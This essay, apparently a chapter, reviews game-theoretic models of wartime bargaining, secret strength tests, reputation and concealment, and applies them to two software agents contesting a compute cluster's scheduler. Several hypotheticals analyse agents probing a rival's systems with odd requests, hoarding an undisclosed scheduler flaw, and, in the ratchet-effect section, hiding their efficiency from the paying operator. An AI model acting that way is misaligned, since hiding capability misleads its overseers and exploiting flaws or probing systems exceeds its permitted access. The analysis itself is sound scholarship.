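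The two states in this model take turns proposing how to divide a continuing benefit. If one refuses the other's proposal, they fight a battle over a single military objective, and the refusing side makes the next proposal. The winner of a battle moves one step closer to total victory, which would give it everything. Both sides suffer losses in every battle and prefer to receive benefits sooner.

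In this model, if both sides know the odds of winning a battle, they settle immediately. Chance alone does not cause a war, even though each battle might leave one side in a better position to make demands. Fighting begins only when one side is unsure of the odds. Here, B knows the odds and A doesn't, and A thinks B may be weak, moderately strong or very strong.

One way A learns about B is from battle results, which B can't control but which are noisy. In a later numerical example by Slantchev, A initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that B is very strong and a 90 percent chance that B is moderate. A wins 15 percent of its battles against a very strong B and 75 percent against a moderate one. One victory lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is very strong from 10 percent to about 2 percent, while one defeat raises it to about 27 percent. Battles alone never completely rule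 out any type, however long the war lasts.

B's behavior in the negotiations can rule out one possibility about its strength. If a weak B would accept a certain offer and any stronger B would refuse it, then a refusal proves to A that B is not weak. But B chooses whether to refuse, so A has to consider whether a weak B would also refuse in order to look strong.

Slantchev's original Proposition 2 described how the two channels work together when both sides are patient. A opens with an offer that only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, they fight, and then B makes a proposal. A moderate B asks for something A will accept. A very strong B makes a demand it knows A will reject, because it would rather fight another battle than be mistaken for a moderate one. After that battle, A offers enough to satisfy a very strong B, and the war ends. A therefore learns how strong B is after at most two battles,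 unless one side has already won outright.

From this he concluded that fighting stops once the two sides' expectations are close enough that they would learn nothing useful from another battle. He calls this the principle of convergence. The two sides need to agree only on how likely the various outcomes are, not on who would eventually win, which fits the observation that most wars end in a settlement well before either side collapses.

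The principle also implies that a weak state can gain by starting a war it expects to lose, provided that its rival thinks it is stronger than it is. It fights a little, then accepts an offer meant for a stronger opponent. Very strong states do worse than they would if everyone knew their strength, because they have to keep fighting to prove it. Slantchev also found that patient states fight longer, because a better settlement later is worth more to them. Stable governments may therefore be harder to settle with.

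### The correction

In a correction with the same main title, *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2006) credits Yoji Sekiya with noticing a mistake in the proof of Proposition 2. The mistake concerns the reasonable proposal that moderate B makes after the opening battle. Slantchev had calculated the least that A would accept as if A, on seeing this proposal, still thought B might be very strong. But very strong B never makes such a proposal, so A should conclude that it faces moderate B, against which it can expect to win more battles, and hold out for a larger share.

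Honesty is then less attractive to a moderate B, which can instead make an outrageous demand and let A think it might be very strong. In the numerical example, with A slightly ahead in the war, a moderate B expects 0.56 of the prize from the outrageous demand and only 0.26 from a proposal that reveals it is moderate. If both sides are patient, a moderate B therefore makes the same demand as a very strong B, and A learns nothing from it.

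The war can still end in a settlement because A also makes offers. On its turn in the same example, A proposes to keep 0.35, which moderate B accepts and very strong B refuses. Allowing for the risk of refusal, A expects 0.34, more than the 0.32 it would keep by making an offer both types would accept immediately.

In the corrected version, very impatient types of B all make the same acceptable proposal because none wants to wait, while very patient types all make the same unacceptable one. Types in between may separate as Proposition 2 described, but Slantchev found no general condition that guarantees this, and separation may be impossible for some parameter values.

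He maintained that the paper's substantive conclusions all survive, which seems right for most of them. Fighting and bargaining still both reveal information, patience still prolongs the war, and the sides can still settle before A knows everything. But his claim that negotiations are more informative than battles needs qualifying. When B is patient, its proposals don't reveal whether it is moderate or very strong, so A has to rely on B's responses to A's offers. This is much closer to the screening in Powell's model than it appeared in the original paper.

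### When expectations do not converge

The turn-taking rules may cause much of the convergence in these models. A side that refuses an offer must fight a battle before anyone can make another, and this fixed delay gives it a reason to concede now. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, let the rivals make and accept offers at any moment. Each side then holds an extreme position for much of the war, waiting for the other to give in, rather than improving its offers in the hope of a prompt peace. Shortening the turns would not have the same effect, because each side would still have to wait for its next one.

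This objection is serious for software agents, which can usually send an offer whenever they like, but it applies mainly to what the sides learn through bargaining. Langlois and Langlois left uncertainty about capabilities out of their model because including it would have meant adding chance to the course of the war, so they did not examine what happens when A can revise its view of B's strength by winning or losing battles.

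Accepting an offer can also be dangerous. In the example with rising offers, weak B reveals its weakness by taking 0.456, and if A could then go back on the deal, A would cut B's share to 0.2. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* analyzes a government and a rebel group with this problem. Weak rebels expect the government to renege, so they won't accept an offer that strong rebels would refuse. The government therefore can't use offers to tell weak rebels from strong ones, and learns which it faces only from how they fight. If the rebels hold out long enough, the government makes one offer that both types accept.

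In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils (2018) raise the problem of uncertainty that fighting does not resolve. In the running example, A might know the odds of a full fight but not how much the fight would harm B. B's record in skirmishes would be the same however great that harm, so A could watch a hundred of them and learn nothing about it. Skirmishes would also not reveal a scheduler flaw that B had found and was saving for the full fight.

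Uncertainty about strength may not explain many real wars. In *Reasons for Peace*, an undated working paper, Ramos-Mercado calculates that one side had ten times the military capacity of the other in at least a quarter of the wars in his data since the 1820s. (The paper gives the share as 25 percent in one place and 35 percent in another.) He finds it hard to believe that Argentina did not know in 1982 that Britain was much stronger. In his model, each side knows the other's military capacity but not whether the other is too obstinate to accept any compromise.

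The figure is less damaging than it looks, because military capacity is only one part of strength. A state might know the exact size of its rival's army and still be badly wrong about who would win. The United States had far more military capacity than North Vietnam or the Taliban, but both ended up in power.

### Animal contests

Unlike historians of war, biologists can arrange the conditions of the limited contests they study. Two animals competing for food or territory don't bargain, so each can only continue or leave.

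The war of attrition, which John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s, is a useful baseline because nobody in it learns anything about strength. Two equally matched animals display at each other, both lose the same amount with every minute that passes, and whichever stays longer gets the prize. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival willing to wait slightly longer would always win. In the stable outcome, each animal quits at random, with the same chance of quitting in any minute however long the contest has lasted. On average, the two together lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth.

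Enquist and Leimar proposed the sequential assessment game in *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour* (1983). In this game, each exchange of blows or displays gives both animals a noisy sample of their relative strength. An animal combines the samples, as A does with skirmishes, and leaves when it has enough evidence that it is weaker. Closely matched animals should therefore fight longer.

In a simplified model, an animal leaves as soon as it has lost two more bouts than it has won. Two equal animals then need 4 bouts on average to settle the contest. If one of them wins 70 percent of bouts, they need about 3.4, and the weaker animal still gets the prize 16 percent of the time. If one wins 90 percent, they need about 2.4, and the weaker animal almost never gets the prize.

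Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested the theory in 1990 with *Nannacara anomala*, a small cichlid fish. They staged fights between pairs of males, some closely matched in weight and others less so. The fish typically began with displays and tail beats, and fights that escalated further went on to biting and wrestling with locked jaws. As the theory predicts, fights lasted longer when the two males were closer in weight.

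That result is weaker evidence of assessment than it seems, as Taylor and Elwood explained in *The Mismeasure of Animal Contests* (2003). If each animal ignores its rival and fights until it reaches its own limit, which is lower for small animals, the smaller one gives up first. In pairs with a large gap in size, the smaller animal tends to be very small, so these fights are short even though neither animal has learned anything about the other. Pairs of equal size give a better test. Two large animals should fight for longer than two small ones if they follow only their own limits, but absolute size should matter much less if they compare strengths. Similarly, an agent that abandons a skirmish on the cluster may have discovered that it is weaker or may have run out of budget.

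## When does secret probing pay?

In a skirmish, both agents see who wins. An agent can also run a test of strength by itself and keep the result secret. On the cluster, B might replay last month's traffic on its own machines to see how it would do in a fight over the scheduler. A might send B's systems a burst of odd requests to see how they cope. These two probes raise different problems, because B might cheat on A's test but has no reason to cheat on its own.

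### When B does not know its own strength

In the running example, B knows its strength from the start. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) drops that assumption. It points out that states often pay to find out how strong they are, and that Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

In the model, chance first sets B's strength, which neither side knows. B then decides in private whether to run a test, at cost *k*, that reveals it exactly. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether B ran the test or what the result was. B then either accepts the offer or fights.

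If B turns out stronger than average by an amount *s*, a fight is worth *s* more to it. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the share of that gain that comes from a better chance of winning, which is A's loss. The rest comes from lower costs of fighting, which don't affect A. At λ = 1 only B's chance of winning is uncertain, and at λ = 0 only its costs are.

Suppose A believes that B has not run the test. A then offers exactly what B expects from a fight on average, which is the least B would accept without testing. This is also the offer at which a test is worth most to B, because any news that B is stronger than average would make it refuse. B would accept a higher offer and refuse a lower one without testing, and either choice would be right for more of its possible strengths, so a test would be less useful.

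### A case with numbers

In this example, a fight costs each side 0.1, as before, and λ = 1. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0.35 to 0.65. (The example avoids the rounder range of 0.3 to 0.7 because one of the model's three regimes vanishes in that special case.) A fight is then worth between 0.25 and 0.55 to B, and 0.4 on average.

A's best offer to an untested B is 0.4. If A is sure that B has run the test, its best offer is

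0.4 + (*c* − *w*/2)/(2 − λ),

where *c* is the combined cost of a fight, here 0.2, and *w* is the width of the range, here 0.3. That comes to 0.45. A offers more because a tested B may have found out that it is strong, and a slightly better offer makes a refusal noticeably less likely.

If B expects an offer *x* of 0.4 or more, the test is worth (0.55 − *x*)²/(2*w*) to B. At an offer of 0.4 this is 0.0375, because half the time B learns that it should fight instead of accepting, and in those cases it gains 0.075 on average. At an offer of 0.45 the test is worth only 0.0167.

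| Cost of the test | How often B tests | A's offer | Risk of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Always | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% of the time | 0.416 | 40% |
| Just under 0.0375 | 86% of the time | Just above 0.40 | Nearly 43% |
| Above 0.0375 | Never | 0.40 | 0 |

B never runs the test if it costs more than 0.0375, so both sides remain equally uninformed and always settle. If the test costs less than 0.0167, B always runs it and fights whenever the result leads it to expect more from fighting than from A's offer.

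Between those two costs, neither always testing nor never testing is stable. If A were sure that B had tested, it would offer 0.45, and B would have no reason to test. If A were sure that B had not tested, it would offer 0.4, and testing would be worthwhile for B. So B tests some of the time, and A makes an offer at which the test is worth exactly what it costs. When the test costs 0.03, that offer is 0.416. It is A's best offer because B tests with probability *w*/(*w* + (2 − λ)(0.45 − *x*)), which here is 90 percent.

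Raising the cost of a test has two opposing effects on the risk of a fight. B tests less often, which lowers the risk because an untested B accepts A's offer. But B will run a costlier test only if A's offers are low enough to make the result matter, and a tested B refuses low offers more often. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that the second effect is larger whenever the range of possible strengths is narrow relative to the costs of fighting. In that case, the risk rises with the cost of the test until B stops testing altogether.

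When tests cost 0.01 instead of being too expensive to run, B's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.457 and A's falls from 0.6 to 0.467, so A loses more than twice as much as B gains.

B would test more readily if it were unsure only of its own costs (λ = 0). A would then offer a tested B 0.425 instead of 0.45, and B would always test at any cost up to 0.026. When B's strength is also in doubt, A has more to lose by fighting a B that turns out strong, so it raises its offer further, which makes the test less useful.

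### How a test can prevent a fight

If the range is wider, so that B's chance of winning lies anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, A's best offer to an untested B is still 0.4, but its best offer to a tested B drops to 0.3. Over so wide a range, a small increase in the offer persuades few extra types of B to accept, and A would have to give the same increase to all the weaker types, so it prefers to gamble on the lower offer.

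B expects 0.4 from a fight, so without a test it always refuses an offer of 0.3. Testing B lowers the chance of a fight after that offer from 1 to 2/3, because one time in three B learns that it is weaker than it thought and accepts.

A would never offer 0.3 to B if it knew B had not tested. At moderate test costs, here between 0.033 and 0.075, it can do so by accident because it cannot tell whether B has tested. In this range A randomly offers either 0.3 or 0.4, and B tests 96 percent of the time. If the cost falls from just above 0.033 to just below it, B starts testing every time and the risk of a fight drops from 68 to 67 percent. The drop is tiny here, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if private information always caused fights.

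Gibilisco and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty about B can make peace more likely, because it leads B to test. This happens only when a good part of the uncertainty is about B's costs. When all of it is about the chance of winning (λ = 1), greater uncertainty never lowers the risk of a fight.

The model has had little direct testing. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century artillery, in which early uncertainty about cannons fueled conflict and later battlefield demonstrations reduced it. This fits the prediction about uncertainty over strength. But everyone could watch those demonstrations, so the study provides little evidence about tests that one side runs in secret.

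### Probing a rival that may cheat

B may want to spoil A's probe, a problem that doesn't arise when B tests itself. In the running example, where B knows its type, a perfect probe is worth 0.1 to A because it prevents every fight. But weak B gains 0.4 by passing as strong, so it would accept any loss up to 0.4 to fool the probe. Strong B has no reason to interfere.

Suppose strong B always looks strong to the probe, and weak B looks strong with probability *f*. The probe is then worth 0.1 − 0.2*f* to A, as long as *f* is at most one half. It is worth 0.06 if a fifth of weak agents look strong, and nothing if half of them do, because a B that looks strong is then strong with probability only 2/3, and A does equally well by risking the low offer. An imperfect probe still prevents every fight until *f* reaches one half, but weak B takes a larger share of the savings as *f* rises.

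So far *f* has been a fixed flaw in the probe. If weak B can choose whether to cheat, the probe loses its value to A much more suddenly. Suppose B knows that A is probing, and weak B can reliably look strong by giving up 0.1. If A trusted the probe, every weak B would cheat, and A would then be wrong to trust it. In equilibrium, half of weak agents cheat, and A offers 0.6 to only a quarter of those that look strong and 0.2 to the rest. The risk of a fight falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, which saves 0.025 on average, but weak B's cheating uses up the same amount. A still expects 0.5, as it did without a probe, so it would be worse off if it gave up anything to get one.

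The same happens whenever weak B must spend less than 0.4 to cheat. Within that range, raising the amount leads to fewer fights, but the extra spending on cheating uses up the saving. Above 0.4, weak B does not cheat, and the probe is worth its full 0.1 again. The probe's value to A therefore depends on how much B must spend to fool it, and reducing the expense of running the probe does not help.

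A can keep the results honest by probing rarely. If weak B has to prepare its deception in advance and expects a probe only one time in five, its average gain from cheating is 0.08, less than the 0.1 it gives up to cheat, so it stays honest. But honest results are valuable, so A is tempted to probe more often than B expects, and B will anticipate this.

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study a similar limit in a long relationship. An employer can hire a worker, fire him or keep him on costly probation, and chooses how intensively to look for proof that he is good or proof that he is bad. A bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. More intensive testing makes imitation more worthwhile, so the employer can test only up to the point where a bad worker would start to imitate. When imitation is cheap and probation is costly, the employer would learn too little from testing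 at that level to justify the wait, so he decides at once. The equivalent for A is to skip the probe and make an offer based on what it already believes.

A tester can also make the test harder. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes an earlier result by Perez-Richet and Skreta, in which the best test has a pass mark above the standard the tester cares about, so that even qualified candidates have to work to pass. This would not suit A, because strong B gets 0.6 whether or not it passes, so it would make no effort, fail, and then fight over the low offer.

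### What secrecy is worth

If B has no idea that A is probing, it has no reason to spend resources on deception. A therefore wants to hide the probe as well as the result. Models of industrial espionage give similar results. In *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014), a monopolist may expand its capacity to keep out a newcomer, whose spying gives it a noisy report of what the monopolist has done. If both know how accurate the reports are, the monopolist benefits from being spied on and a relatively accurate spying system leaves the newcomer worse off, but if only the newcomer knows, an accurate system helps it.

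The first of those results depends on the newcomer spying on capacity, which a monopolist that knows it is being watched can use to commit itself visibly. B cannot make itself strong just because A is looking. *Entry with two correlated signals* (2021) is closer to A's problem, because the newcomer gets a noisy report of the monopolist's costs, which determine how strong a competitor the monopolist is. In the standard model, the newcomer stays out if efficient and inefficient monopolists charge the same price. A report of intermediate accuracy can lead it to enter anyway, and some of that entry is unprofitable. A moderately accurate probe can likewise lead A to start a contest it would have done better to avoid.

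Spying on a rival's plans may do more for peace than probing its strength. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), two players each receive a report of what the other plans to do and can then call off their own plan. They clash most often when the reports are least informative, and never when the reports are perfect. But this depends on a rival being able to change its plan when it sees a bad match coming, and a weak B cannot change its type.

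A probe is also hard to keep secret once A starts using the results. Without a probe, A would offer everyone 0.2, so if it always offers 0.6 to strong rivals and 0.2 to weak ones, its offers soon reveal the probe. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, models this with a player who secretly knows a rival's every move but must appear to be guessing. The rival keeps a running estimate of how often the player guesses right and leaves for good once the estimate passes a threshold.

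Suppose the rival initially estimates the player's chance of guessing right at one in four (as if it had seen one right guess and three wrong ones) and leaves once that estimate exceeds one half. The player can be right twice in a row, but a third right guess would end the game. A player who values the next round at less than about 62 percent of the current one takes the third win and reveals its skill. A more patient player misses on purpose, wins the next round, and keeps alternating forever. Wang admits that the rival is mechanical. A thinking rival would probably notice the alternating wins and losses.

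### Fighting back against small probes

B might also discourage probing by retaliating, apart from any penalty a platform might impose. If A's burst of requests does a little harm, B can ignore it or strike back. Striking back may harm B more than the probe did, but later probers may see it and stay away.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 why this is harder than it sounds. His example is a chain store that faces a challenger in one town after another. In the last town the store has no later challenger to impress, so it gives way. The challenger in the second-to-last town knows that a fight there would change nothing in the last, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights.

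Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small doubt is enough to reverse this. Suppose each challenger gains 1/2 if the store gives way and loses 1/2 if it fights. An ordinary store loses 1 by fighting, but challengers think there is a one-in-ten chance that this store is tough, meaning that it prefers to fight even in the short run. With *n* towns left, a challenger stays away if it thinks the chance of a tough store is above (1/2)ⁿ. One in ten is between 1/16 and 1/8, so nobody challenges the store until only three towns are left.

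At that point the next challenger enters. An ordinary store fights the challenger one time in three, and if the store fights, the estimated chance that it is tough rises to one in four. Even if that estimate starts at one in a thousand, challengers stay away while more than ten towns remain.

By the same reasoning, a weak B that expects many probes would retaliate against the early ones just as a tough B would. A would learn nothing about B's type from the retaliation, and would not probe at all if it expected B to retaliate. However, the tough store may be one that loses little money by fighting or one that enjoys fighting, so a reputation for toughness does not distinguish strength from resolve.

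In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1981) reach much the same conclusion by assuming that challengers suspect the firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. They show that the reputation is worth more, and the firm will pay more to keep it, when there are more future challenges and the firm is more patient. Their historical examples include the "fighting ships" that ocean shipping lines used against new competitors, though they admit that it is hard to tell whether any of that price cutting was meant to deter later competitors.

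The reputation is fragile. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a single concession proves that the store is ordinary, and every later challenger enters. The reputation also weakens as the end of the game approaches, and it never forms if the store cares too little about the future. For example, if being left alone is worth 2 to the store, it gives way to the first challenger when it values each period at less than a third of the one before.

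Selten's argument also applies in full again if it is common knowledge that the store is ordinary, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private knowledge by each challenger is not enough, because the store might still fight to impress challengers who are unsure what the others know.

For software agents, the most doubtful condition is that later challengers can see how B responded and recognize B. B loses its reputation entirely if it changes its own name, but a prober that returns under a new name doesn't weaken that reputation, because in the model it makes no difference whether the challenges come from one rival or many.

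If A also has a reputation to protect, probing can turn into a war of attrition. Kreps and Wilson show this for a single challenger that returns repeatedly and may itself be tough.

### Are AI agents' tests cheap enough?

Gibilisco and colleagues model states and give no figures for real tests, so applying their regimes to AI agents is an inference. Whether an agent tests itself depends on the test's cost relative to the prize. With the narrow range of strengths used above, an agent disputing computing time worth $10,000 would always test itself if the test cost less than about $167, and never if it cost more than $375. Rehearsing overnight on a copy of the scheduler probably costs well under $167. In a dispute over $10 of capacity, the same rehearsal might cost too much to be worth running.

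For large disputes, then, cheap computing should push agents towards the low-cost regime. If tests are too expensive to run at first and gradually get cheaper, the risk of a fight jumps from zero to nearly 43 percent in the moderate regime, then declines to 33 percent in the low-cost one. Some tests may stay moderately expensive however cheap computing becomes, because a rehearsal needs a faithful model of the rival, and a trial on the real scheduler could expose a flaw that B was saving for the fight.

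Speed could matter more than cost, because an agent that can test itself in seconds can wait to see A's offer first. Gibilisco and colleagues note that A will then sometimes make an offer good enough for B to accept without testing. When a test costs 0.01, an offer of 0.4725 is enough. A keeps 0.5275 instead of 0.467, B also does better than before, and there is no test or fight. B has no reason to test early, because at that offer the result is worth exactly what the test costs. A would rather let B test and risk a fight only if a test costs less than about 0.0005, or $5 in the $10,000 dispute.

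Tests that take few resources are also easy to repeat, but repeating a noisy test does not always make a fight less likely. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a limited number of noisy signals about relative strength can leave the risk of war higher than no signals at all, although the risk falls in the very long run. In the running example, if A starts out 70 percent sure that B is strong, it makes the safe offer and never fights. If A then gets a secret probe as noisy as a skirmish, and B does nothing to spoil it, one probe raises the risk of a fight from zero to 21 percent, because a misleading result can lead A to gamble on the low offer. A second probe lowers the risk to 6 percent, and a third raises it to 15 percent. The risk approaches zero only after many more probes, and only if their errors are independent, which may not be true when A runs the same test on the same software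 again.

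## When does it pay to hide strength?

In most of the models so far, a strong B either wants A to know its strength or has no reason to care. But A may use that knowledge for more than improving its offer. If B is strong because it has found a flaw in the cluster's scheduler, A can have the flaw patched once it finds out, which weakens B's bargaining position.

### When disclosure lets the rival prepare

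Suppose A and B split equally whatever they save by not fighting, and B can prove its strength without using any resources. If A could not use the proof to prepare, a strong B would settle for 0.7. If A can prepare after seeing the proof, strong B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A fight would then be worth 0.4 to each side, and they settle for 0.5 each. If B stays silent instead, A assumes B is weak and offers 0.3. B refuses and fights an unprepared A, which is worth 0.6 to B. B does better by hiding its strength, although the fight wastes 0.2 and leaves A with only 0.2.

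Under an equal split, if B reveals its strength, it gets a share equal to its chance of beating a prepared A. A strong B therefore hides its strength when that chance is below 0.6, because it would then lose more from A's preparation than the 0.1 it loses by fighting. The threshold depends on who has the bargaining power.

| Who gets the 0.2 saved by settling | Strong B gets by disclosing, if preparation cuts its chance to 0.5 | Strong B gets by hiding and fighting | B hides if preparation would cut its chance below |
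|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both, equally | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When A makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, any useful preparation at all is reason enough to hide.

Both sides would rather accept a deal that gave B 0.65 than have this fight. They can't reach that deal because A would agree to it only if it knew that B was strong, and it would then prepare and offer 0.5 instead. B would again gain by revealing its strength if A could commit to not preparing, or if B could prove its strength without exposing the flaw.

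*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) models this problem as bargaining between two sides, A and B. B can attack by a route that both sides understand or by a second route whose merits only B knows, and A has to choose which one to defend. A first makes an offer. B can accept it, fight, or prove how good the second route is, which involves no direct loss. If B proves it, the two sides split equally what they save by not fighting.

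For example, suppose strong B attacks by the second route and wins with probability 0.8 if A defends the first route and 0.4 if A defends the second. Weak B has no good second route, so it attacks by the first and wins with probability 0.2 if A defends the first and 0.4 if A defends the second. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If B discloses its strength, it gets 0.4 if strong and 0.2 if weak. If A defends each route half the time, strong B expects 0.5 from a fight, so it hides its strength. Weak B expects 0.2, the same as from disclosure, so it is willing to fight some of the time, hoping that A is defending the second route. In equilibrium, A meets two weak attackers for every strong one.

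Weak agents never fought in the earlier examples with a single final offer, but here there would be no war without them. If only strong B ever fought, A would know which route to defend as soon as the fight began, and B might as well have disclosed. A could buy peace with an offer of just over 0.25, which weak B prefers to fighting. It won't bother if strong opponents are rare, here fewer than one for every fourteen weak ones, because most weak opponents disclose and settle for 0.2 anyway. (Lindsey's model also has a middle type, whose second route works only by surprise. In this example it always discloses.)

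Lindsey's main case is the 1991 Gulf War. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait. Iraqi commanders also expected heavy American losses and thought Washington would then seek a settlement. The planners instead chose to go around the Iraqi western flank, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. Lindsey argues that the United States could easily have proved that this was possible, since most of the satellite navigation receivers it relied on were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought. But Iraq would then have moved its forces to meet the attack. The case is consistent with the model but doesn't test it, because nobody knows what Iraq would have conceded to a threat it believed.

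Lindsey also describes a Confederate general who revealed his strength in 1862 by letting the Union officer defending Munfordville, Kentucky, ride along his lines and count his guns. The officer surrendered. Revealing it may have been safe here because the defender, surrounded by an army of about 24,000, could do very little with what he saw.

### What states reveal and what they conceal

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study the same choice in long peacetime competitions, where a state can reveal a secret capability to impress its rivals or save it for a war. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if they doubt that the rival could counter it. In the running example, the second condition means that strong B's chance of winning stays close to 0.7 after B reveals its capability.

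Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, reviews a study whose main case is American antisubmarine warfare during the Cold War. By his summary, both superpowers had to keep reconsidering what to show as the technology changed. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to come fairly close to American shores. When the range increased and Western tracking improved, the submarines moved to waters near home, where surface ships and shore-based aircraft could protect them. A state whose rival can respond like this has good reason to keep its best tracking methods secret.

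In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken examines American programs that revealed capabilities in different ways, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft and the Homing Overlay Experiment, a missile interception test. Both secrecy and openness can backfire. In *Invisible Stop Signs*, LaMonica (2021) argues that secrecy weakened deterrence in 1973, when Israel failed to deter Egypt and Syria, but that France would have benefited from more secrecy about the Maginot Line, which Germany knew in detail.

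Holmes objects that the choice is rarely all or nothing. A navy can show that it can hit distant ships while keeping the missile's technical details secret. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practiced using it in realistic conditions. B has a similar problem if it never tries its scheduler flaw on the live system. A routine update might also remove the flaw before B uses it.

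### Pretending to be weak

Strong B can also act like a weak agent. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev models a dispute in which the informed side makes a single demand. The other side can accept it, or refuse and then decide whether to arm before they fight. The result depends on the assumption that arming is worthwhile against a strong opponent but not against a weak one.

In a version of the running example, B makes the demand. If A refuses, A can spend 0.1 on arming, which lowers strong B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 and weak B's from 0.3 to 0.25. In one equilibrium, weak B demands 0.53, while strong B demands 0.53 half the time and 0.7 the other half. A accepts the demand for 0.53. When B demands 0.7, A concludes that B is strong, and 56 percent of the time A refuses, arms and fights. Strong B expects 0.53 from either demand.

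Weak B benefits when strong B imitates it. If strong B always demanded 0.7, A would know that any agent asking for less was weak, and would concede only 0.4.

A bigger advantage from surprise makes strong B feign weakness less often, because A arms on weaker suspicion. If arming lowered strong B's chance to 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would feign weakness only a quarter of the time.

Slantchev also describes a feint meant to draw the rival into a fight. Suppose A can arm for 0.06, but this lowers strong B's chance of winning only to 0.6. The modest demand is then 0.48, less than the 0.5 that strong B would get by fighting an armed A. Strong B makes it only because A sometimes refuses and fights unprepared, which is worth 0.6 to B.

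The lure is the less secure of the two results. When Slantchev lets both sides choose how hard to fight, the strong side still feigns weakness, but the lure disappears because the weak side won't take the risk. He suspects this is due to the particular formula he used for the chance of winning. Both results also require that B cannot prove its strength. Otherwise, as Lindsey points out, a strong B would prove it and get its high demand without a fight.

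Slantchev's historical example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American-led forces from uniting Korea, and an open mobilization might have deterred them. Instead, it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. The American command estimated there were at most about 70,000, launched an offensive, and met a massive counterattack. Slantchev thinks China gave up some chance of deterrence in return for surprise. Some scholars believe Chinese leaders wanted to fight anyway, in which case China gave up nothing by hiding its troops.

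Trager finds the same incentive to hide resolve. A state determined to fight may hide its determination to catch the rival unprepared, even in some cases where the rival would have given way.

### Being asked for more

An agent may also hide its ability from someone it works for, to avoid being given a higher target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, a term that comes from Soviet planning. Planners raised a factory's target once it had shown that it could produce more, so managers who understood this held output back.

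Suppose the cluster's operator pays B to process one batch of jobs this month and another next month. Each batch costs B 1 in computing if it is efficient and 3 if it is not, and only B knows whether it is efficient. If there were only one batch, an efficient B would accept any payment above 1. With two batches, accepting less than 3 proves that B is efficient, and the operator will then pay only 1 next month. If B refuses and the operator concludes that it is inefficient, B will be paid 3 next month, a profit of 2. An efficient B will therefore accept a first offer only if it is at least 3, which an inefficient B would accept too, so the operator learns nothing.

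This result depends on the operator being unable to promise not to use what it learns. If the operator could commit to the same rate for both months, an efficient B could safely accept less than 3. Competition can also make it safer to reveal efficiency, because an agent known to be efficient can take its work elsewhere. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments with people, which nearly vanished when either employers or workers had to compete.

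### Ambiguity about what an agent has built

The running example takes A's uncertainty about B as given, but B may have created it. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no private information. They invest in military capacity, then bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight with what they have built. Meirowitz and Sartori show that the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

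In the running example, suppose B starts out weak and can secretly make itself strong by spending 0.2 before A makes a final offer. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.6, and B would do better not to arm and save the 0.2. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 0.2, and B would do better to arm and fight, which leaves it with 0.4. In equilibrium, B arms two times in three and A makes the low offer half the time, so they fight one time in three.

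Each side expects a payoff of 0.4. They would expect the same if A could see B's choice, because B would always arm, A would always offer 0.6, and they would never fight. Secrecy causes the fights but also reduces B's spending on arms by a third. The risk of war depends on B being unable to prove what it has built. Lindsey notes that the outcome is peaceful when Meirowitz and Sartori let states reveal their capacity perfectly.

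*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) examines ambiguity that persists even though proof is available. A is a big power, and B is a small one that can invest in advanced weapons but may fail to acquire them. B then allows or refuses inspections, which are always accurate, and A decides whether to attack. A may be a hawk that always attacks, a dove that never attacks, or an opportunist that attacks if it thinks B is probably unarmed.

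If A always finds out whether B is armed, being unarmed is dangerous, so B always tries to arm. If B never allows inspections, some opportunists leave it alone even when it has no weapons, so it has less need to buy them. When weapons are expensive enough, B tries to arm less often, and every type of A can be better off without inspections. But some opportunists attack an armed B that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed.

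In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an armed B may keep inspectors out because showing its weapons could provoke A to attack. The model assumes a small chance that B is "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists, and A would take a voluntary display of weapons as a sign of craziness. If A were less afraid of a crazy B, armed states would always reveal their weapons, and A could infer that any B that refused inspection was unarmed.

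A can also influence what B reveals. In another equilibrium, some opportunists send a tough message, and B responds by trying to arm and allowing inspections if it succeeds. Hawks and doves have no use for the information, so they send a conciliatory message to make B less likely to arm.

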